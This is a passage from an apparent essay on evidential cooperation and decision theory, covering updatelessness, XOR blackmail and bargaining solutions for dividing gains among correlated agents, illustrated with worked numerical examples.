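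The drawback is that she will sometimes make a sacrifice that she knows nobody will return. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other 19 players are updateless and will do whatever she does, and a 10 per cent chance that they are all free riders. A policy of cooperating is worth 0.9 × $38 = $34.20, while defecting is worth $5. If the postal worker then tells her that all 19 will defect, she knows they are free riders, but she still leaves the C on her card and gets nothing instead of $5.

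She might try to avoid this by cooperating unless she hears that everyone else will defect. But if all the correlated players adopt this rule, any forecast of universal defection the postal worker gives them will come true. The rule saves her $5 among free riders, but it costs her $33 whenever he makes such a forecast to a group that would otherwise have cooperated. On these figures, the unconditional policy is better if he would do that more than about 1.7 per cent of the time.

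The updateless player is exploited in one sense, because she knowingly suffers one-off exploitation when she is among free riders. But her policy is not a losing one, because before she heard the forecast, it had a much higher expected value than defecting. It would be a losing policy if the chance of being among correlated players were below about 13 per cent.

An organiser who knew her policy could also exploit it by seating her with 19 free riders and sharing the $38 she gives them. If she had allowed for such organisers, she would have committed to defecting when she saw signs of the trap, which an updateless agent can do. Her protection therefore depends on how well her earlier beliefs anticipated the people who might try to exploit her.

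Some philosophers will reject the repair even when those beliefs are accurate. Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, traces the case for that theory to the claim that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. Updatelessness is open to the same objection, since a causalist can agree that the policy benefits the agent and still deny that it is rational to give up $5 at the counter for nothing.

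### Whom a later self should help

An agent who expects to learn more might want to decide now how her later self will choose. Oesterheld thinks agents who take non-causal considerations into account would commit themselves to updatelessness. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an EDT agent would want a narrower commitment.

In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which each player can pay $1 to give the other $10. The options are a program that always defects and an updateless one. Two updateless programs would almost certainly make the same move. Alice thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob will choose the updateless program, but she doesn't regard her own choice of program as evidence about his.

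If Alice deploys the updateless program, it will cooperate, because by its own calculation cooperating is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and defecting is worth almost nothing. But Alice expects Bob's program to cooperate half the time whichever program she picks, so she prefers the defecting program, which is worth $5 to her. The correlation that leads the updateless program to cooperate therefore gives Alice no reason to deploy that program.

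Finnveden concludes that an agent choosing her successor wants it to benefit the agents whose choices depended on hers when she chose it, and not agents correlated only with the successor. For the player with the postcard, this means that a commitment made at home is worthwhile only if making it is evidence that enough other players are committing too. If they aren't, a later self who cooperated out of sympathy for other updateless players would be giving away her money.

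### Evidence worth having

Finnveden argues that evidence about how strong the dependence is can be valuable to a cooperator. He sets aside observations that are themselves correlated with what an agent will do, which excludes harmful forecasts like the postal worker's.

Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, so cooperating is worthwhile if δ is more than 1/3. A button will reveal whether δ is 0.5 or 0.1, and both think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is 0.5. If they pay without pressing the button, each expects to gain 0.8 × $0.50 − 0.2 × $0.70 = $0.26. If they press it and pay only if δ is 0.5, each expects to gain $0.40, so the information is worth up to 14 cents.

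Before they press the button, δ is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, and pressing it leaves this average unchanged. They can therefore learn when cooperation is worthwhile without making cooperation less worthwhile overall. But learning the postal worker's forecast lowers δ whatever the forecast is.

Finnveden's result is stranger when the dependence goes in one direction. Return to the triangle in which Alice can influence Bob, Bob can influence Carol, and Carol can influence Alice, in the evidential sense. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to the person whose choice is evidence about hers. Now suppose that each of the three links is equally likely to be complete or absent, and that finding out about one link costs 10 cents. Alice's expected gains are:

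| Alice's policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Help Carol without checking anything | $0.50 |
| Help Carol only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.15 |
| Help Carol only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.90 |

Alice does better to check whether Carol can influence her than whether she can influence Bob, even though her influence on Bob is her only reason to help anyone. If she checks her influence on Bob, she has evidence that Bob will check his influence on Carol and help Alice only if he has some, which is no use to Alice. If she instead checks whether Carol can influence her, Bob's corresponding policy is to check whether Alice can influence him, and he will then help her in exactly the cases where her choice made a difference.

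On this argument, an agent should look for evidence about who can influence her. Finnveden says he still finds the conclusion puzzling. He also warns that Alice mustn't count her own decision as evidence, because if she takes her decision as given, nobody can influence it and she would have no reason to help anyone.

### A partner who knows more

The partner may also be the one who knows what the other player will do. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* raises the possibility that distant superintelligences know so much about us that, from their point of view, our actions are already fixed. Suppose doing a favour lowers the giver's payoff by 2 and raises the recipient's by 5, and the partner already knows that Alice will cooperate. Its own choice then gives it no evidence about hers. If it follows EDT without being updateless, it will defect, because returning the favour would only lower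 its payoff by 2. It would also defect if it knew that she was going to. Alice can work this out, so she has no evidential reason to cooperate either.

The paper suggests that updatelessness might help here, but Alice has a reason to cooperate only if her partner's choice varies with hers. If the partner cooperates regardless of what it knows, as the updateless player does at the post office, Alice receives 5 whatever she does, and her choice is still no evidence about the partner's.

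A partner meets this condition if it predicts her choice and cooperates exactly when it expects her to cooperate. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 2, she should cooperate if its predictions are right more than 70 per cent of the time, the same threshold as for a player who merely tends to match her choice. The two don't have to think alike, as long as one can predict the other well enough.

The partner benefits from this policy because it gains 3 from mutual cooperation and nothing from mutual defection. But once it has predicted that Alice will cooperate, it could gain 2 more by defecting. It therefore needs a commitment, or an updateless way of deciding, to keep matching her choice. Alice also needs some reason to believe that it has such a commitment or way of deciding.

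### Reciprocity, correlation and kindness

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* recommends Paul Christiano's discussion of this subject, which separates this kind of reciprocity from correlation and adds a third reason to cooperate. Christiano imagines two civilisations that meet once through a wormhole, each sending one player. A player who cooperates has a 1 per cent chance of dying, and a player who defects imposes a 2 per cent chance of death on the other. Each therefore faces a 1 per cent risk if both cooperate and a 2 per cent risk if both defect, but each is safer defecting, whatever the other does.

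The first reason is kindness, *K*, which is how much a player values the other's survival relative to her own. The second is correlation, *C*, the part of δ that comes from the similarity of their decisions. The third is reciprocity, *R*, the part that comes from the other player predicting her decision and responding to it. Christiano's condition for cooperating is

*R* + *C* + *K* > 0.5

The 0.5 is the cost divided by the benefit, so with a cost of 2 and a benefit of 5 it would be 0.4. A player with *R* = 0.25, *C* = 0.1 and *K* = 0.2 should cooperate, although none of the three would be enough alone.

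The sum assumes that a cooperator always gives up the same amount and provides the same amount, whatever the other player does. It also slightly overstates the case for cooperating when kindness and dependence are both present. If a player's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate, it is also evidence that he will take on a 1 per cent risk, which matters to her if she is kind. With that risk included, the condition becomes δ + *K* − δ*K*/2 > 0.5, where δ is *R* + *C*. A player with δ = 0.22 and *K* = 0.3 passes Christiano's test with 0.52 but fails the stricter one with about 0.49.

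Christiano doubts that reciprocity alone will often be enough, because people today can't predict strangers well. But he suggests that even weak predictions might matter to someone who cares about other people in her position. Suppose the other player can tell only that she is one of 1,000 similar people, each facing a partner who reciprocates. If her cooperation raises each member's probability of cooperating by an average of 0.1, partners who judge the group correctly will be 0.1 more likely to cooperate with each member.

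If she cares only about herself, she takes on a 1 per cent risk to avoid a 0.2 per cent risk. If she cares equally about everyone in the group, she counts about 100 people taking on a 1 per cent risk and 1,000 people avoiding a 0.2 per cent risk, so the benefit is twice the harm. This reasoning holds only if the partners' beliefs about the group follow the truth as closely as she assumes, which Christiano considers the most doubtful step in the argument.

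### Paying for good news

A partner that knows a lot about an agent could also use that knowledge to take her money. The standard example is XOR blackmail, where "XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a version in which a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

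If she follows EDT, she pays. Given the letter, paying means that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means that she has them and loses $1,000,000. But her payment does nothing about termites, which were either there or not before he wrote. It only affects when he sends the letter:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
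| **She would refuse** | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If one house in ten has termites, homeowners who would pay lose $100,900 on average, and those who would refuse lose $100,000. The predictor collects the $900 difference. Paying is therefore an exploitable policy in the strict sense, and the predictor can profit from it without lying or threatening anyone. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky objects in *termite dilemma* to calling this blackmail, saying that people don't normally use the word this way.

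An updateless homeowner refuses because, before any letter arrived, she would have expected a policy of refusing to leave her $900 better off than a policy of paying. If a letter comes, she learns that she has termites, but her refusal didn't cause them. Soares and Levinstein reach the same answer through functional decision theory, since the output of her decision procedure affects the predictor's letter but not the termites. A causal decision theorist also refuses. A homeowner who pays loses money by acting on a correlation, which is the opposite of the buyer's mistake in the Adversarial Offer.

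The tickle defence, which explained why EDT needn't recommend giving up gum, doesn't help her, because the letter itself connects her choice with the termites. It implies that she has no termites if she pays, however well she knows her own inclinations.

Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, accepts the general approach behind her payment, arguing that people make better decisions by considering what their decisions reveal than what they cause. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* cites him as defending EDT in this case too. The usual objection, which goes back to Lewis, is that EDT recommends acting like an ostrich and managing the news instead of the facts. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed thinks this objection fits a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend that,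 and the homeowner who pays isn't deceiving herself, because her house really is free of termites.

An evidentialist can add that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. She has received it, so the averages for all homeowners may seem irrelevant. This is a reasonable defence of paying once the letter has come, but it doesn't protect her from the predictor, who decides which homeowners receive letters and takes $1,000 from every payer without termites. An evidentialist who considered the problem before any letter came would want to bind herself to refuse.

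Isaacs and Levinstein describe another case that needs no unusual predictor. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light shows red with 90 per cent probability after tails and 10 per cent after heads, and the captors erase his memory between rounds. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too, and he knows that he will always choose the same way. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he pays, the chance appears lower because his own earlier payment may have made the light red, so EDT recommends paying.

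The calculation depends on a disputed view about what John should infer when he doesn't know which round he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein also discuss a rival view, on which paying brings him no better news. If the view they prefer is right, following EDT means spending money to make a warning less informative. An updateless John keeps his dollar, because paying can't change how the coin landed.

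## Players with unequal resources and tastes

A cooperator can do badly even when everybody cooperates, if the terms of the exchange favour the others. In most of the games so far, the terms were obvious because every player was in the same position. Oesterheld describes a case where the terms aren't obvious. Three players whose decisions are strongly correlated each have some cake and can send any part of it to the others. They know one another's tastes but can't communicate, and they must send their cake before any arrives.

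| | Value of a vanilla cake | Value of a strawberry cake | Owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 2 | 1 | One of each |
| **Player 2** | 1 | 4 | Three vanilla |
| **Player 3** | 1 | 1 | One strawberry |

If the three players keep everything, as causal decision theory recommends, they get utilities of 3, 3 and 1. Oesterheld suggests a redistribution that gives player 1 one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 one strawberry cake and player 3 two vanilla cakes, which raises their utilities to 5, 4 and 2.

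He notes that infinitely many other divisions would also make everyone better off. Some are better than his for two players and no worse for the third. For example, player 1 could give player 3 the strawberry cake in exchange for three-quarters of a vanilla one, and both would gain. So even players who are certain to cooperate have to work out what to send.

### Adding up the players' values

The players might try to maximize their total value. All the strawberry then goes to player 2 and all the vanilla to player 1, which raises the total from 7 to 16. Players 1 and 2 get 8 each, but player 3 gives away a cake and gets nothing, even though nobody defected. Player 3 could have guaranteed at least 1 by keeping the strawberry, so accepting these terms isn't worthwhile, however strongly the players are correlated.

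The total also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. A player's utilities describe how that player would trade one thing for another. Player 3 likes both flavours equally, so values of 3 and 3 represent this player's tastes as well as 1 and 1 do. With values of 3 and 3, the total is largest when player 3 gets all the vanilla. Nobody's tastes have changed, but player 1 now gets 0, player 2 still gets 8, and player 3 gets 4 in the original units.

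A common remedy is to rescale each player's utilities so that the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. Here each player's best outcome is getting all six cakes, which is worth 10 to player 1, 12 to player 2 and 6 to player 3. Dividing by these figures and adding up again gives 8, 8 and 0, so the remedy doesn't help player 3. Oesterheld objects that if a beggar and a millionaire have different preferences and their rescaled utilities count equally, the millionaire has to spend half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets very little back.

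### The case for impartial weights

Oesterheld nevertheless thinks that cooperators should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. He relies on a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that whenever everybody likes one option at least as much as another, a compromise ranks it at least as high. Given standard assumptions about rational preference, that compromise is equivalent to maximising some weighted sum of utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even allows an agent to put all the weight on its own values.

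Oesterheld argues against agents giving extra weight to their own values. An agent who does so has evidence that correlated agents are doing the same, and together they miss opportunities. Suppose Alice and Bob each count their own values double. Each will then refuse to give up 1 to provide the other with 1.9, although both would gain 0.9 if both did it. Oesterheld was only moderately confident that biased weights always waste something, and he had no formal proof. Treutlein later proved it for agents who each contribute separately to the total and whose options vary smoothly.

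The proof shows that biased agents do worse as a group, but that doesn't mean each of them should give up her bias. If δ is 0.5, Alice can expect only 0.95 in return for giving up 1, so she is right to refuse. Impartial weights suit perfectly correlated agents. In a large world, they also suit agents whose choices are as strongly correlated with strangers' choices as with the choices of agents who share their values.

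Oesterheld proposes choosing the impartial weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. For the cake players, the best equal-gain division gives 4.57, 4.57 and 2.57, a gain of 1.57 each. This method still requires comparing one player's units with another's, but a mistake in the comparison does less harm. Tripling player 3's utilities changes the division to 5.54, 5.54 and, in the original units, 1.85. Player 3 gains less than before, but all three still gain.

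The players can't reach such a division just by agreeing on weights. Maximising a weighted sum gives each flavour to whoever has the highest weighted value for it, so with two flavours, at least one of the three players gets nothing. Oesterheld notes that the only exceptions are ties. With weights of 2, 1 and 4, vanilla has a weighted value of 4 for players 1 and 3, and strawberry has a weighted value of 4 for players 2 and 3. All three can then get some cake, but the weighted sum doesn't determine how much each gets.

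### Choosing terms by bargaining theory

Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the outcome directly. In one of his examples, rescaling utilities to have equal variance, which Oesterheld considered promising, would require one player to give up 1 so that the other gains 3. The second player cannot help the first, so the first should refuse.

He models the choice of terms as a bargaining problem, although the agents never actually bargain. The model consists of the outcomes they could jointly produce and a baseline, the "disagreement point", which is what they get without a compromise. For the cake players, the obvious baseline is 3, 3 and 1. He then suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the baseline. (It is a different idea from a Nash equilibrium, though both come from John Nash.) If *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the players' payoffs,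 they should maximise

(*u*₁ − 3)(*u*₂ − 3)(*u*₃ − 1)

with no player below the baseline. The product is zero if anybody gains nothing, so player 3 can't be left out. Tripling player 3's utilities triples the product for every division, so it doesn't change which is best.

With the players' payoffs weighted by 2, 1 and 4, no cake is worth more than 4 to anyone, so 2*u*₁ + *u*₂ + 4*u*₃ is at most 24 for any division of the six cakes. The baseline accounts for 13 of this, which leaves 11 to share. The product of the gains is largest when the three weighted gains are equal, at 11/3 each. Dividing by the weights gives gains of 11/6, 11/3 and 11/12, and so payoffs of about 4.83, 6.67 and 1.92. These payoffs result if player 1 gets 29/12 vanilla cakes, player 2 gets 5/3 strawberry cakes, and player 3 gets the rest.

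Treutlein also discusses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could possibly have. The various rules give:

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's redistribution | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Largest plain sum | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Equal gains | 4.57 | 4.57 | 2.57 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.79 | 5.30 | 2.28 |
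| Nash bargaining | 4.83 | 6.67 | 1.92 |

Player 3 would prefer equal gains to the Nash solution, and player 2 would prefer the reverse. Treutlein prefers the Nash solution to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it follows from a few plausible axioms, so distant agents are more likely to arrive at it independently. He also found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution, though he acknowledges that Nash's fame may partly explain this.

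### Groups that would do better alone

A compromise is stable if no group of players could all do better by cooperating only among themselves. Players 1 and 2 own four vanilla cakes and one strawberry. If player 2 took the strawberry and three-quarters of a vanilla cake, player 1 would get 6.5 and player 2 would get 4.75. Both would do better than under equal gains or Oesterheld's redistribution, so they would have a reason to leave player 3 out. A slightly different split would also give both of them more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But no two players can both do better on their own than under the Nash solution here. To give player 2 as much as 6.67 without player 3's help, player 1 would have to accept 2.67, less than he gets by keeping his own cake.

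Treutlein finds that the Nash solution can be unstable when some players contribute little. If agents contribute separately to one another's payoffs, some stable compromise always exists, provided that any group breaking away expects the remaining players to respond in the way that is worst for the group, choosing only among options that are efficient for the remaining players. If the remaining players would instead go back to serving their own values, there may be no stable compromise, because cooperation between two players can harm a third.

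Finnveden gives a small example of this harm. Two players each have a button that costs its owner $1, takes $1 from a third player and gives the other button-owner $3. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player can pay $1 to give each of them $1, but this raises the three players' combined gain to only $3. The first two can get $4 without her, so she must still lose at least $1 if they are to do as well with her help. She would prefer nobody to cooperate, but she can't prevent her loss by refusing to cooperate herself. Finnveden suggests she might help anyway and hope that the others send some of the money back, so that she loses $1.50 instead of $2, but he isn't sure that this hope would be reasonable.

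### Uncertain partners and consistent beliefs

Unlike the cake players, distant agents don't know one another's tastes and resources. In Treutlein's full model, each agent knows its own type (its values and circumstances) and can only assign probabilities to everyone else's. A compromise specifies what each type should do, and its payoffs are each type's expected payoffs given that type's beliefs.

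Treutlein adapts the Nash solution by raising each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability before multiplying, so common types count for more, and splitting a type into two identical ones doesn't change the result. In one example, three-quarters of agents are of one type, and value rises with the square root of resources. If all agents serve only their own values, the common type gets 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. The Nash solution raises these to about 0.92 and 0.39. The rare type gains proportionally more because there are more agents of the other type to help it.

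None of this shows that an evidential reasoner should carry out her part. To argue for that, Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents share one set of probabilities for their combined acts. Every act with positive probability must be at least as good for the agent as any alternative, given what each act indicates about what the others will do.

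In a prisoner's dilemma with *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, suppose both players think there is a 99 per cent chance that both will cooperate and a 1 per cent chance that both will defect. Each expects 3 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. This remains true as the 1 per cent shrinks towards zero, so certain mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. The example includes a small chance of defection because we can't calculate what an act indicates if its probability is zero. Certain mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium.

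Treutlein proves that any outcome that gives every type at least as much as a Nash equilibrium does is a dependency equilibrium. For the cake players, equal gains, the Nash solution and Oesterheld's redistribution therefore all qualify. The outcome with the largest plain sum doesn't, because it gives player 3 less than the 1 they can always get by keeping the strawberry. Requiring a dependency equilibrium therefore rules out the worst terms but leaves several possible. It also takes the players' beliefs about their correlation as given and assumes that all players share the same beliefs, an assumption Treutlein himself considers too restrictive.

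The bargaining solutions don't account for the strength of the correlation, which can determine whether a player gains from cooperating. Under Oesterheld's redistribution, player 2 gives up three vanilla cakes, worth 3 to her, for a strawberry cake worth 4, so she gains only if the correlation δ exceeds 0.75. Under the Nash solution, she gives up the same cakes for strawberry cake worth 6.67, so δ only has to exceed 0.45.

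### Different stakes and different influence

Finnveden's terms for a deal account for how strongly the players' choices depend on each other. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each thinks that following a joint plan makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the plan tells Bob to send *x*, Alice expects to gain 0.5*x* − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − *x*. Both gain if *x* is between $2 and $2.50, and at $2.33 they gain about 17 cents each.

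An agent who thinks she has less influence needs better terms. If Alice thinks she makes Bob only 30 percentage points more likely to follow the plan, he has to send more than $3.33. Bob will accept this only if his own influence on her is greater than before. If he makes her 80 points more likely to follow the plan, he can afford to send up to $4.

Alice might therefore be tempted to understate her influence to justify asking for more, but Bob may be doing the same. If both cut their estimates from 50 points to 40, Alice needs more than $2.50 and Bob can't offer $2, so they make no exchange.

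In a large world, an agent's influence on those who share her values also matters. Finnveden imagines that Alice wants only paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob wants only staples and can make either product for $6. Each has 10 points of influence on the other. The product of their influences and rates of benefit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, far below the 1 required for an exchange between two agents.

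Suppose there are a million agents like Alice and a million like Bob, and each has 20 points of influence on others of the same kind. In the proposed trade, each agent like Alice makes six staples instead of one paperclip, and each agent like Bob makes *k* paperclips instead of *k* staples. Agents like Alice expect to gain 100,000*k* paperclips and lose 200,000, so they benefit only if *k* is more than 2. Agents like Bob expect to gain 600,000 staples and lose 200,000*k*, so they benefit only if *k* is less than 3. If *k* is 2.5, both groups expect to gain, even though no exchange was possible between Alice and Bob alone.

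The number of agents on each side doesn't affect whether an exchange is possible. If there were ten times as many agents like Bob, each could do a tenth as much. But the two sides have to agree about the numbers, and they may not, because an agent may reasonably take her own existence as a sign that agents like her are common. If each side thinks it is twice as numerous as the other, the paperclip side needs *k* to be above 4 and the staple side needs it to be below 1.5.

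The exchange also fails if influence within each side is 40 points instead of 20. Finnveden expects agents to have more influence on those who resemble them, and DiGiovanni thinks the difference may be large. For the exchange to work in this example, an agent's influence on the other side has to be at least about 41 per cent of her influence on her own side. The threshold is that low because of the sixfold difference in cost.

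### Which acts correspond, and compared with what

All these calculations assume that when one agent does her part, others become more likely to do theirs, even though the parts may be very different. Oesterheld asks whether player 1, after sending player 2 some strawberry cake, should expect her to send vanilla, and how much. In Oesterheld's redistribution, player 1 ends up with one more vanilla cake than he started with. He can therefore keep both his cakes and wait for player 2 to send him another, while player 3 sends player 2 the strawberry. Player 1's part of the plan is then the same as defecting, so doing it is hardly evidence that the others are being generous.

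According to Finnveden, the corresponding acts are choices of method. Each agent decides to look for and follow a joint plan that every participant expects to gain from, that divides the gains fairly and that others are likely to find. Since this method doesn't refer to anyone's particular situation, one agent's decision to use it may be good evidence that others are using it. Finnveden acknowledges that it is unclear whether this still works when agents are guessing at one another's beliefs, or when cleverer agents would revise the method.

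Treutlein sees a deeper difficulty in deciding what an agent's act indicates. The agent has to work out what a similar but not identical agent would do in a different situation, while that agent is trying to work out the same thing about her. She can't settle the probabilities before choosing, because how she plans to respond may affect what she should expect the other to do.

The agents also need to agree on a baseline for judging a compromise. Oesterheld mentions comparing it with no compromise, with what an agent should expect if she defects, or with a compromise among the others that leaves her out. Treutlein adds a baseline at which each player picks a fallback to strengthen its bargaining position. This baseline can leave a player worse off than if everyone had served their own values. Agents in evidential cooperation don't make threats, but they don't bargain either, so he doesn't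 rule it out.

The baseline can also depend on what the agents know. In another of Oesterheld's examples, one agent values strawberry cake at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Tomorrow each will control a machine that can send one cake to its controller or 1.2 cakes to the other agent. Both machines will make the same flavour, but the agents don't yet know which.

If they agree today to maximise the plain sum, all the cake will go to whoever prefers that flavour. That agent gets 4.4 and the other gets nothing, so if each is equally likely to be the one who prefers it, each expects 2.2. If both always send their cake to the other, each expects only 1.8, and if both keep it, 1.5. Tomorrow they learn that the flavour is vanilla. The strawberry lover could now get 1 by keeping the cake, and would like to change the weights. Oesterheld recommends that both commit to today's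 weights, so one of them will knowingly accept a loss.

Cooperators who use different baselines can harm one another unintentionally. Suppose player 3 uses the ordinary baseline of 3, 3 and 1, but player 2 assumes that she and player 1 would cooperate even without player 3. Her baseline is 6.5, 4.75 and 1, which gives a Nash solution of about 6.88, 5.50 and 1.19. Under both players' solutions, player 1 can send his whole strawberry cake to player 2. Player 3 follows the solution for the ordinary baseline, sending player 2 two-thirds of a strawberry cake and expecting 19/12 of a vanilla cake in return. Player 2 follows the solution for her own baseline and sends only 9/16 of a vanilla cake. Player 3 started with a cake worth 1 and ends up with cake worth about 0.90.
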